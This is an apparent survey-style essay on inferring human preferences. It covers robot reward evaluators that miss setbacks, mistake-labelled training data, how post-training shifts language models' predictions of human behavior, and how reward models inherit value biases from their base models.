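| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 24% | 70% |

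The prompt for the two general-purpose models stated that undoing an achievement can reduce the score and instructed them not to force scores upward. The models still missed about three quarters of the setbacks. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared neighboring frames two at a time, it detected 36 percent of them, but about two thirds of the setbacks it reported were false alarms.

Liang and colleagues also examined 131 attempts that included a setback or ended with the task incomplete. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these attempts. This could happen even if the evaluators weren't tracking time, because a robot that keeps moving purposefully looks as if it is making progress.

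The dropped cup is one of the easier cases. After a drop or a failed release, general-purpose models reported a setback 10 to 36 percentage points more often than overall. After the robot put something in the wrong place, the increase was at most 4 points. The specialized models did somewhat better on wrong placements, but none detected more than half. If the person in the example carried the cup smoothly to the sink, the model would have to check the destination against the instruction to notice the mistake.

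Evaluators were much better at judging how an attempt ended. In tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. RoboReward missed nearly every setback, but 93 percent of the tenth of attempts it scored highest were fully complete, compared with 47 percent in a random selection. This accuracy is enough for choosing good recordings to train on, but telling a person's mistakes from their preferences also requires understanding the steps along the way.

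None of the evaluators could report that the camera showed too little to judge. When comparing pairs of frames, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress in 55 to 99 percent of steps where nothing relevant was visible. This is partly because the prompt required them to answer either +1 or −1.

All these tests use robots and give the evaluator the task instruction, so they measure whether a model recognizes success, not whether it can discover what a person values. In reward inference, the instruction is unknown. Someone who drops a paper cup into a bin moves much like someone who drops a cup by accident. An evaluator should reward that movement if told that the task is to throw the cup away, and penalize it if told that the task is to put the cup on the table. Even a perfect score on RRM-Bench-1K would not show that a model can work out which instruction fits the person.

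### Using human verdicts instead of the clock

Models probably miss the setbacks partly because their training data contains too few of them. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading robot reward models gave too much credit to unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that only looked like the task. They blame a shortage of recorded failures, and report that including even a modest amount of real bad behavior in the training data improved the models' agreement with human judgments.

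Some developers create artificial failures by playing successful videos backward. In reverse, the person carrying the cup would walk backward and return it neatly to the counter. Liang and colleagues note that real drops happen forward in time, so a model trained on reversed video may learn to recognize the reversal instead of accidents.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, recorded real mistakes in the ReSTEP dataset. It contains 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours in total, of robots handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 episodes, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object, and then recovers. Annotations mark the stages of each task and the frames in which a mistake occurs.

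Within a stage, the target score normally rises in a straight line. During a marked mistake it falls by β per frame, where

β = min(α, v / L)

Here α is the rate at which the score had been rising, v is the score just before the mistake, and L is the number of frames the mistake lasts. The second quantity, v / L, keeps the score from falling below zero. After the mistake, the score rises linearly again and reaches its normal level at the end of the stage.

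We can apply the rule to the cup by treating the whole trip as one stage, counting time in seconds, and marking seconds 10 to 14 as a mistake. The score had been rising by 0.05 per second, which is less than v / L (0.5 / 4 = 0.125), so during the mistake the score falls by 0.05 per second.

| Time | Event | Elapsed-time label | ReSTEP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The person sets off with the cup | 0.00 | 0.00 |
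| 10 s | The cup slips | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 s | The cup is on the floor | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 14 s | The cup is back in hand | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 17 s | The person is carrying the cup again | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 20 s | The cup is on the table | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A human judgment now overrides the assumption that progress rises with time. But the person marks only that something went wrong, and the rule determines how much the score falls. The drop depends mainly on how long the mistake lasted, so breaking the cup and fetching another within four seconds would lower the score by the same amount. The marked mistakes cover only about 1.3 percent of ReSTEP's frames, and in the rest of each stage the score still rises steadily with time.

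Marking a drop as a mistake is a normative assumption, as it is with the "obvious errors" that Gorman and Armstrong discuss. Few people would dispute it here because the robot is supposed to put the bottle in a basket. An annotator watching an unlabeled video of a person would first have to decide what the person was trying to do. ReSTEP doesn't test the assumption that the last frame is the goal, because every episode ends in success.

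Wang and colleagues trained their model, REMORA, on these targets. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average error was 1.1 points for parcels and 3.3 for bottles. An earlier model, SARM, trained on the same targets, had average errors of 1.8 and 3.5. These results don't show how much the mistake labels helped, since there was no comparison with a version trained without them. Only one of the 196 parcel episodes in the test contained a mistake, compared with 25 of the 120 bottle episodes. Wang and colleagues did not use the usual measure, correlation with elapsed time, because it would penalize a model for correctly lowering its score after a drop.

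### Mistakes in videos of people

Researchers have also annotated videos of people's mistakes, which are useful because they often end in a state the person didn't want. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019) describes a collection of "fail" videos from the web, annotated with the moment when an action stops being intentional. People's annotations were highly consistent, and the models of the time did much worse. *Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) adds written descriptions of the goals and failures, and proposes that models need examples of failure to learn the difference between what people do and what they are trying to do.

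*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects mistakes in first-person video of people carrying out multi-step procedures. The system keeps one record of the steps people performed, including mistakes, and a separate record of the progress it accepts as valid. It learns what counts as valid from correct demonstrations, so someone still has to decide which demonstrations are correct.

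Another approach measures progress by how objects move rather than by time. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns from human video to predict object motion and treats the predicted motion as what people prefer at each step. With ten demonstrations and an hour of practice, a robot improved at its task, and the reward clearly outperformed earlier ones based on time to the goal. The new reward replaces their normative assumption with the assumption that people want objects to go where people usually move them. Like Boltzmann rationality, this treats typical behavior as correct, so a common bad habit would count as a preference.

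Fail videos are relatively easy to annotate because something visibly goes wrong. In a video of the smoker who wishes to quit, an annotator has no such moment to mark, because the smoker's movements all go as intended.

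## Base and post-trained models as sources of priors

A video of someone lighting a cigarette doesn't show whether that person wishes to quit, so a system that needs this judgment might get it from a language model. Many openly available language models come as both a base model, which has only learned to predict its corpus, and a post-trained model, which is the base model trained further on instructions, human preferences or rewards to make it a useful assistant. GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the other language models described so far are post-trained. The two versions can assign very different probabilities to the same human behavior.

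### How post-training changes probabilities

In a common form of post-training, human raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high reward. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best solution to this trade-off:

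P_new(y) = P_base(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A larger β gives the reward more weight. (The paper's β is the inverse of this one.) This is the formula for Boltzmann rationality, except that each option starts with its probability under the base model. It also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A system that takes its prior from a post-trained model therefore starts from probabilities that the raters' approval has already changed.

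Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model has to say what a smoker who wishes to quit does when a friend offers a cigarette at a party. The base model's probabilities match what such people do, and the raters prefer answers in which the smoker behaves sensibly. With β = 1, the calculation is:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
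| Smokes it | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Declines | 0.30 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.72 |
| Goes home | 0.10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

With β = 2, the probability of smoking falls to 0.03.

As with the choice of a sure $45, the change matters once a system uses these numbers as likelihoods. Suppose people who are happy to smoke accept the cigarette 90 percent of the time, and both kinds of smoker are equally common. If someone accepts, the odds that this person is happy to smoke are 3 to 2 using the base model's numbers and nearly 5 to 1 using the post-trained model's.

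The example assumes that approval of the smoker's conduct carries over into predictions about the smoker. This need not happen, because a rater who asked for a forecast might reward an accurate one. But Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, prove that if the base model already matches human behavior, any reward that distinguishes between the answers makes the match worse. If the base model is off, reweighting can correct it only when the reward for each answer equals

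r(y) = (1/β) log(P_human(y) / P_base(y)) + constant

For example, if 80 percent of these smokers accepted the cigarette, the raters would have to give the highest reward to the answer in which the smoker gives in.

Yuan and colleagues looked for such a pattern in three well-known datasets of human preferences. Their scores, which estimate the logarithm in this formula, ranked human answers above a model's answers in essentially every test pair. But they barely predicted which of two answers people preferred, and among answers of similar length, they performed at or below chance.

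They also trained models on answers posted and voted on in online forums. Giving more weight to popular answers made unseen human answers less probable than equal weighting did. Favoring unpopular answers or shuffling the weights at random had the same effect. The loss of fit therefore comes from uneven weighting, while the raters' preferences determine which answers become more probable.

Real post-training doesn't always follow the formula. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes up to three stages for the Olmo 3 models. In one version, the first stage trains the model to imitate about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, which the formula doesn't cover. Developers can also drop the penalty. The training objective then no longer includes the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so the best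 policy in the example would always answer that the smoker declines.

### Predicting people's moves in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of base and post-trained models in strategic games. It tested how well 120 pairs of openly available models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four types of multi-round games. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value over time. In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer about a product's quality, 20 times in a row. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange offers for a single item. The fourth type consists of ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

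Each model received the rules and the history so far, and Shapira and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each possible decision, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The winner of each comparison was the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions. The researchers excluded comparisons in which either model put too little probability on the permitted decisions, or in which neither reached a correlation of 0.3. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. Without these exclusions, base models won 380 and post-trained models won 100.

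Some of the gaps were very large. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions. The post-trained version's correlation was −0.36, so it tended to give acceptance a higher probability where people were more likely to refuse. Even the better model reached a correlation of 0.5 in only four comparisons, though predictions of single yes-or-no decisions rarely correlate strongly with the outcomes.

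The prompt format could have favored the base models, since they normally receive plain text while post-trained models receive text marked up as a conversation. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the conversation format. The ratio in the main test was 9.7 to 1, so the format may explain part of the advantage but not most of it. Telling the models to predict what a participant had decided didn't help the post-trained ones, and base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation with that instruction.

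The result reversed when there was no history to consider. Shapira and colleagues also tested the models on 2,416 games that people played only once and on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 on the one-shot games, leading on all 12 types, and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. They also led in the first round of the longer games, though only narrowly in negotiation.

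| Test | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues use the reweighting formula to explain this pattern. Raters approve of fair and cooperative conduct, so post-training suppresses the bluffing and retaliation that develop as people get to know an opponent. In a single round, people have less reason to depart from the textbook answer. The reversal is evidence against the idea that post-training simply damages the models, because damaged models should do worse everywhere.

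However, the explanation covers two standards, approved conduct and correct calculation. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium than base models' were. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, which raters would be unlikely to call cooperative. Post-training may instead pull models toward approved conduct in some situations and toward correct calculation in others. Ge and colleagues' finding that mathematical training makes models' own choices more rational is consistent with this. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure how raters would have scored the moves, so their data can't separate the two influences.

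### Winning on lotteries while overestimating rationality

The lottery result need not contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that post-trained models expect people to be more rational about gambles than they are. A model can overestimate people's rationality and still score higher than a base model, especially when the score is a correlation.

In three invented problems, option A has the higher expected value, and people choose it 55, 65 and 75 percent of the time. A post-trained model predicts 80, 90 and 100 percent, and a base model predicts 65, 55 and 75 percent. The post-trained model's predictions have a correlation of 1 with people's choices, although each is 25 points too high. The base model's predictions are off by less than 7 points on average, but their correlation is only 0.5 because the first two are in the wrong order. A comparison by correlation would therefore favor the post-trained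 model, but an interpreter that used its percentages as likelihoods would badly underestimate how often people make mistakes.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a score that does penalize such errors, based on the probability a model gives to each response a person made. Their dataset, Psych-201, covers 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. In the three model families they tested, post-training lowered the fit to human responses in every domain, most of all in experiments on reasoning and language. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap between base and post-trained models widened across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

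Overconfidence in the most likely response could explain only part of the problem, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also pick people's most common response less often than base models do. The training target seems to matter more than further training itself. Further training on psychology experiments improved Centaur's fit to human behavior by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks it had not seen.

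Information about the individual hardly helped either kind of model. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses to the prompt, and the effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Arcanjo and colleagues' travel recommender also gained little from personal profiles on most datasets. A prior from a language model may therefore be informative about people in general but provide very little information about the person being observed.

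### Fewer opinions

Opinion surveys show the narrowing more directly. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine early language models with the US public on 1,498 survey questions. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. This matched what OpenAI had reported about its raters, though Santurkar and colleagues caution that the tested models might have had different raters. One of these models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, even where the public was divided.

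In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared how closely the base and chat versions of one model, Llama 2 7B, matched the public's survey answers. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the base version had an error of 0.173 and the chat version 0.308. Giving every answer equal probability produced an error of 0.178, so the base version was hardly better than a uniform guess and the chat version was much worse. Further training on survey data reduced the errors to 0.106 for the base version and 0.109 for the chat version, so post-training had evidently not made the chat model unable to represent a range of opinions. Even after this training, the chat version had a larger error than the base version on a second survey from a different institution, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

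The problem persists in newer models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave six post-trained models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, descriptions of 640 people and had the models answer survey questions as each person. On average, the models' answers were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the real population's. On an environmental question with nine options, people's answers covered 36 pairs of options, while GPT-6 Sol's covered only 19.

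Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emulate or Estimate?* that much depends on how the question is put. They tested three pairs of open models on 59 questions about economics. In one test, a model played many survey participants, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, it directly estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer. The table gives the average errors, measured as the percentage of answers that would have to change to match the public's. A uniform guess has an error of 27.1.

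| Model | Playing participants, base | Playing participants, post-trained | Estimating percentages, base | Estimating percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Base models were much better at playing participants, although by this measure they barely beat the uniform guess. Post-trained models were generally better at estimating percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6, which has no available base version, had the lowest error at 14.2. Post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent of it.

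Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss one explanation, that post-training selects a single assistant character, which then has to imitate everyone else. This character also tries to answer factual questions correctly, which would explain the better estimates. Post-training may therefore leave much of a model's knowledge about people intact while changing how it acts when it imitates them.

### Which model should reward inference use?

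These results favor a base model for predicting behavior when the system simulates people one at a time, or when behavior depends on a long history with someone else. They favor a post-trained model when the model can give percentages directly. The strongest systems may also make up for some of the predictive ability lost in post-training. Huang and colleagues found that leading commercial models were especially good at predicting individuals, but couldn't compare them with their base versions, which the companies don't release.

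However, predicting behavior more accurately does not show which parts of it reflect goals and which reflect errors. Even if a base model correctly predicts that 60 percent of smokers who say they wish to quit will accept the cigarette, the figure doesn't show how many gave in to temptation and how many wanted to smoke but felt obliged to say they wished to quit. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) similarly argues that in psychology, a close fit to behavior is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

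A base model contains judgments about mistakes because its corpus does. Given a story that ends with the smoker thinking back on the party, it might continue with regret in one sample and indifference in the next. This variety could be useful, since it may reflect disagreement among people. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a wide spread of answers can also come from uncertainty that has no basis in what people think. A system would still need a rule for turning the samples into a verdict, and counting them would favor the view that people write down most often. Base models are also awkward to question. When Shapira and colleagues replaced a structured ending to the prompt with a looser one, the probability on the permitted decisions fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

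A post-trained model can give a clear verdict on request and apply the same standard to many cases. That standard comes partly from the raters and partly from the developer, who chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides what else to reward. Most raters judged which reply was better, which is a different question from whether a stranger made a mistake by smoking a cigarette. According to *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026), the usual methods also fit a single target for each prompt and treat disagreement among raters as noise. If most raters prefer a reply that treats a religious fast as a free choice and a minority prefer one that treats it as an error, training can make the majority's normative assumption the model's answer.

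A system could use a base model to predict behavior and a post-trained one to evaluate it. Suppose the post-trained model, given what the smoker said and did before the party, assigns a probability of 0.8 that this person really wants to quit. The person then accepts the cigarette. If 60 percent of people who want to quit would accept, as the base model predicts, and the figure for those happy to smoke is still 90 percent, the probability falls to 0.73. If the system also takes its predictions from the post-trained model, which predicts that only 19 percent of people who want to quit would accept, the probability falls to 0.46. The system would then conclude that the person probably wants to smoke, although it started from the same 0.8.

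The arrangement also keeps the normative assumption in one place, where a developer can inspect the 0.8 or replace it with a figure from another source. That figure would still come from the raters and the developer, and the base model's predictions could not show that it was wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested combining base and post-trained models in reward inference. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two without combining them. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) combines them, but to generate text. The base model supplies the next word where it is confident, and the post-trained model supplies it otherwise.

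A test would also have to check that "wants to quit" means the same thing in both models' estimates. The base model's 60 percent covers everyone whom writers describe in those words, including people who say it only to please a doctor. The post-trained model's 0.8 may cover only people who would be glad if a friend hid their cigarettes, and those people might accept far less often.

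## How a base model's values persist in a trained reward model

A developer who distrusts a language model's verdict on the smoker could collect human verdicts and train a reward model on them. But the developer would usually start with a language model, replace the part that outputs the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train from there. The starting model therefore influences both the reward and the prior in the post-training formula.

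The human data constrain the reward only through the pairs of answers that raters compared. Scores for other answers depend on how the network generalizes, and pretraining shaped most of that network before raters compared any answers.

### Scoring every possible answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a direct way to look for what remains of the base model in a reward model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000, and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. The search poses a value-laden question, tries each token in the vocabulary as the answer, and ranks the tokens by reward. Because it tries every token, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

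Christian and colleagues applied this to ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and had the same preference data, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. Variants of "love" took six of the top seven places in the Gemma-based model, while variants of "freedom" took the top three in the Llama-based model. "LOVE" came fourth in the Llama-based model, only 0.11 points below the top word on a scale that ran from about −11 to 3, so the two models ranked the two ideas differently but scored both highly.

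### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured such differences across many words, using lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success," "skills" and "freedom." The other covers communion, the forming and keeping of relationships, with words such as "love," "family" and "friends."

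The study tested ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, with 54 prompts. These were 27 wordings of a question asking for the best thing and 27 of a question asking for the worst. The wordings varied in their adjective, scope ("ever," "of all time," "in the world") and request for a single word.

When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When asked for the worst thing, the models showed the reverse pattern. A model that gave "freedom" a high score in any context would not show this reversal.

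The groups' average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed bell curves, a rank drawn from the group that favors a category would be better than one drawn from the other group about 61 percent of the time. The Llama-based models favor agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while those of the Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words.

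A second set of lists, for five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as the best thing, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the worst thing, this difference between the families clearly reversed only for care. The family that ranked authority, loyalty or sanctity words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst, which looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than like a value.

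This comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting model, because the models also differ in size, developer and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion.

### Reading two language models as a reward

If the split came from the starting models, it should already be visible in them. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the post-trained versions and the versions with only pretraining showed the same split as the reward models.

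They also compared the two language models across all the tokens they share. Running the post-training formula backward gives the reward that would turn one model into another:

r(y) = (1/β) log(P_Llama(y) / P_Gemma(y)) + constant

The formula describes the difference between Llama and Gemma as a reward, even though Llama wasn't made by training Gemma. Christian and colleagues call this an implicit reward model. Training Gemma to give Llama's answers would require rewarding the tokens with a high r.

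In practice, the raw ratio gives absurd rankings because most of a vocabulary consists of tokens that neither model would ever output as an answer. Their probabilities are tiny but can still differ by a factor of a million. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (P_Gemma + P_Llama) × (log P_Llama − log P_Gemma)

Some invented probabilities show the effect:

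| Answer | P_Gemma | P_Llama | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| A fragment of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

The code fragment is the bigger difference between the models by raw ratio, but the weighting reduces it to almost nothing because no user would see the fragment.

To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy," and tested which of eight candidate formulas could identify the change. The weighted score put all ten words at the top. One other formula did equally well, but its ranking depends on which model comes first, whereas swapping the models in the weighted score only reverses its ranking.

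The score for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B ranked "Freedom" first out of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. This is strong evidence that the families differ on one question, but they don't divide cleanly between two kinds of value, since "Friend," a communion word, ranked sixth on Llama's side.

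### Same data, different starting models

In the most important experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same settings and preference data for both so that only the starting model differed. The data was either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

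The gap between the two models was widest at the start of training on the Skywork preference data. Training narrowed it over the first four saved copies, but the gap then stopped narrowing before it closed. As the models moved closer, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers," while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy."

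The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did. Smaller datasets left a clear gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. The reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned toward communion more than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the Llama-based model did not shrink at all during training on Skywork, and a gap remained even with 106,000 comparisons.

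A pair of reward models from another developer still differed substantially after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training included a term that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

These runs show that the starting model matters when the human data are the same, but not whether the difference would survive every kind of training. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so retraining the whole network might change more. The starting models had also been through their makers' post-training, so the evidence that the difference comes from pretraining is the earlier comparison of probabilities, not these runs.

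Experiments with other measures gave similar results. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen and Llama on each of two feedback datasets with each of two methods. They asked each trained model what a speaker would tell someone whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. From the answers, they inferred how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind. This is itself a small case of reward inference with a Boltzmann planner. The feedback data shifted these weights, but Qwen still gave more weight to being informative than Llama did.

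*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) swapped the instruction data of two language models and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. A model's own biases are weak evidence of which errors it expects from people, but the result suggests that starting from a different base model could change an interpreter's implicit planner as well as its values.

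A starting model's size can matter more than its family, though. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared reward models trained with the same pipeline from different starting models. On questions the models could otherwise answer correctly, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model favored a user's wrong answer 31 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for a Qwen-based model of the same size and 43 percent for a much smaller Qwen-based model.

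### Why ordinary preference data corrects so little

Most preference data contain few comparisons that bear on freedom and love. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked language models' stances on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, during post-training. Training the models to imitate example answers changed their stances early and sometimes greatly. Later training on two popular preference datasets usually changed them much less, although support on the topic of climate change still rose by 20 to 27 percentage points with two of the three training methods. The preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in style, so the raters' choices revealed little about values.

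Bhatia and colleagues then wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. One method raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when they opposed it. Another method, which penalizes departures from the model's earlier behavior, hardly changed the model's position in either case.

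This result comes from language models and may not transfer directly to reward models. But it suggests that the 100,000 comparisons in Christian and colleagues' experiment reflect how seldom ordinary data set agency against communion. A few thousand pairs that do so might close the gap sooner, though Christian and colleagues did not test this. A developer would still have to know about the difference before collecting data to correct it.

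A reward model may also keep some of its base model's preference for familiar text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text written by their own starting model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the training data. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that common words tend to get higher rewards whatever their emotional tone. A Llama-based reward model may therefore score "Freedom" highly as the greatest thing ever partly because Llama gives that answer a high probability. In that case, the score reflects what people tend to write when asked that question, and not only what the raters preferred.

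### Two developers with the same human data

None of these experiments tested whether a reward model can infer what someone wanted from an account of what they did, which is a different task from ranking one-word answers. A model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" might still correctly infer that a particular person moved home for love.

The split also doesn't show which family is wrong. If there is one correct ranking of freedom and love, at most one family can match it, and both could be mistaken. Christian and colleagues compared their ten reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models' average agreement was 0.29 with the visitors and 0.55 with one another. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. Five models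 ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. But the visitors weren't a representative sample, and votes on pairs such as the universe and sliced bread are a poor standard for human values.

The split still matters for reward inference because two developers can train on the same human data with the same recipe and get different value judgments. Suppose a woman turns down a promotion in another city and stays near her aging parents. She may value being close to them and have chosen well, or she may want the career and have given in to guilt. Each developer uses a reward model to score the two explanations and converts the scores to probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, with β set to 1. If the Llama-based model scores the guilt explanation 0.5 higher than the other, that explanation gets a probability of 0.62. If the Gemma-based model scores it 0.5 lower, it gets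 0.38.

The scores are invented, and nobody has tested whether a preference for agency words carries over to judgments like this. If it does, watching her for longer won't help, as in the nightly cake example. The choice of starting model would then act as a normative assumption, even if the developer chose the model for its speed or price.

A developer can look for such cases by training a second reward model on the same data from a different starting model. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of any disagreement is due to chance. If the two starting models consistently lead to different verdicts, the human data are not enough to determine the verdict.

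## Whether agreement among interpreters makes an attribution correct

If reward models built from two different language models produce the same verdict on the woman who turned down the promotion, a developer will be tempted to trust it. People likewise trust one another's verdicts when they agree. When a commuter runs after a departing bus, everyone at the stop assumes that the commuter wanted to catch it and left home too late, and the commuter would probably say the same. Such agreement makes it seem that a theorem that behavior cannot reveal what people want must contain an error.

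Armstrong at first found the result counterintuitive, and he has stated the case against it himself. People often estimate what someone wants by watching them. The person being watched often confirms the estimate, and it also helps predict what they will do next. People therefore seem to be able to infer preferences from behavior.

### A shared capacity for empathy

Armstrong's answer is that people bring the missing assumptions with them. He supposes that everyone has an evolved capacity for empathy, E, which takes a person's history and returns an estimate of their preferences. Evolution is lazy, in his phrase, so E varies little between people. Let h be what outsiders can observe of a person K, and let h\* be K's own view of the same history, including K's private thoughts. For two observers, H and J,

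E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h) ≈ E_K(h\*)

The observers agree with each other because their capacities are alike, and K agrees with them because K uses the same kind of capacity to interpret K. Predictions can also be good even if the behavior doesn't contain the answer. A second capacity turns E's output into predictions, and it works well with E because the two evolved together.

Agreement about a tree is evidence of more than shared assumptions, even though eyes are also shared, evolved equipment, because natural selection could correct errors in vision. An animal that sees a branch where there is none will fall. A person who picks the wrong decomposition of a neighbor's policy suffers no such harm if the predictions are right, and all decompositions of the same policy make the same predictions.

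Armstrong's account also predicts disagreement where people's capacities differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans typically explained behavior by the person's character, while Indians explaining the same behavior gave more weight to the circumstances. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambling problems in which many people's answers conflict with expected utility theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

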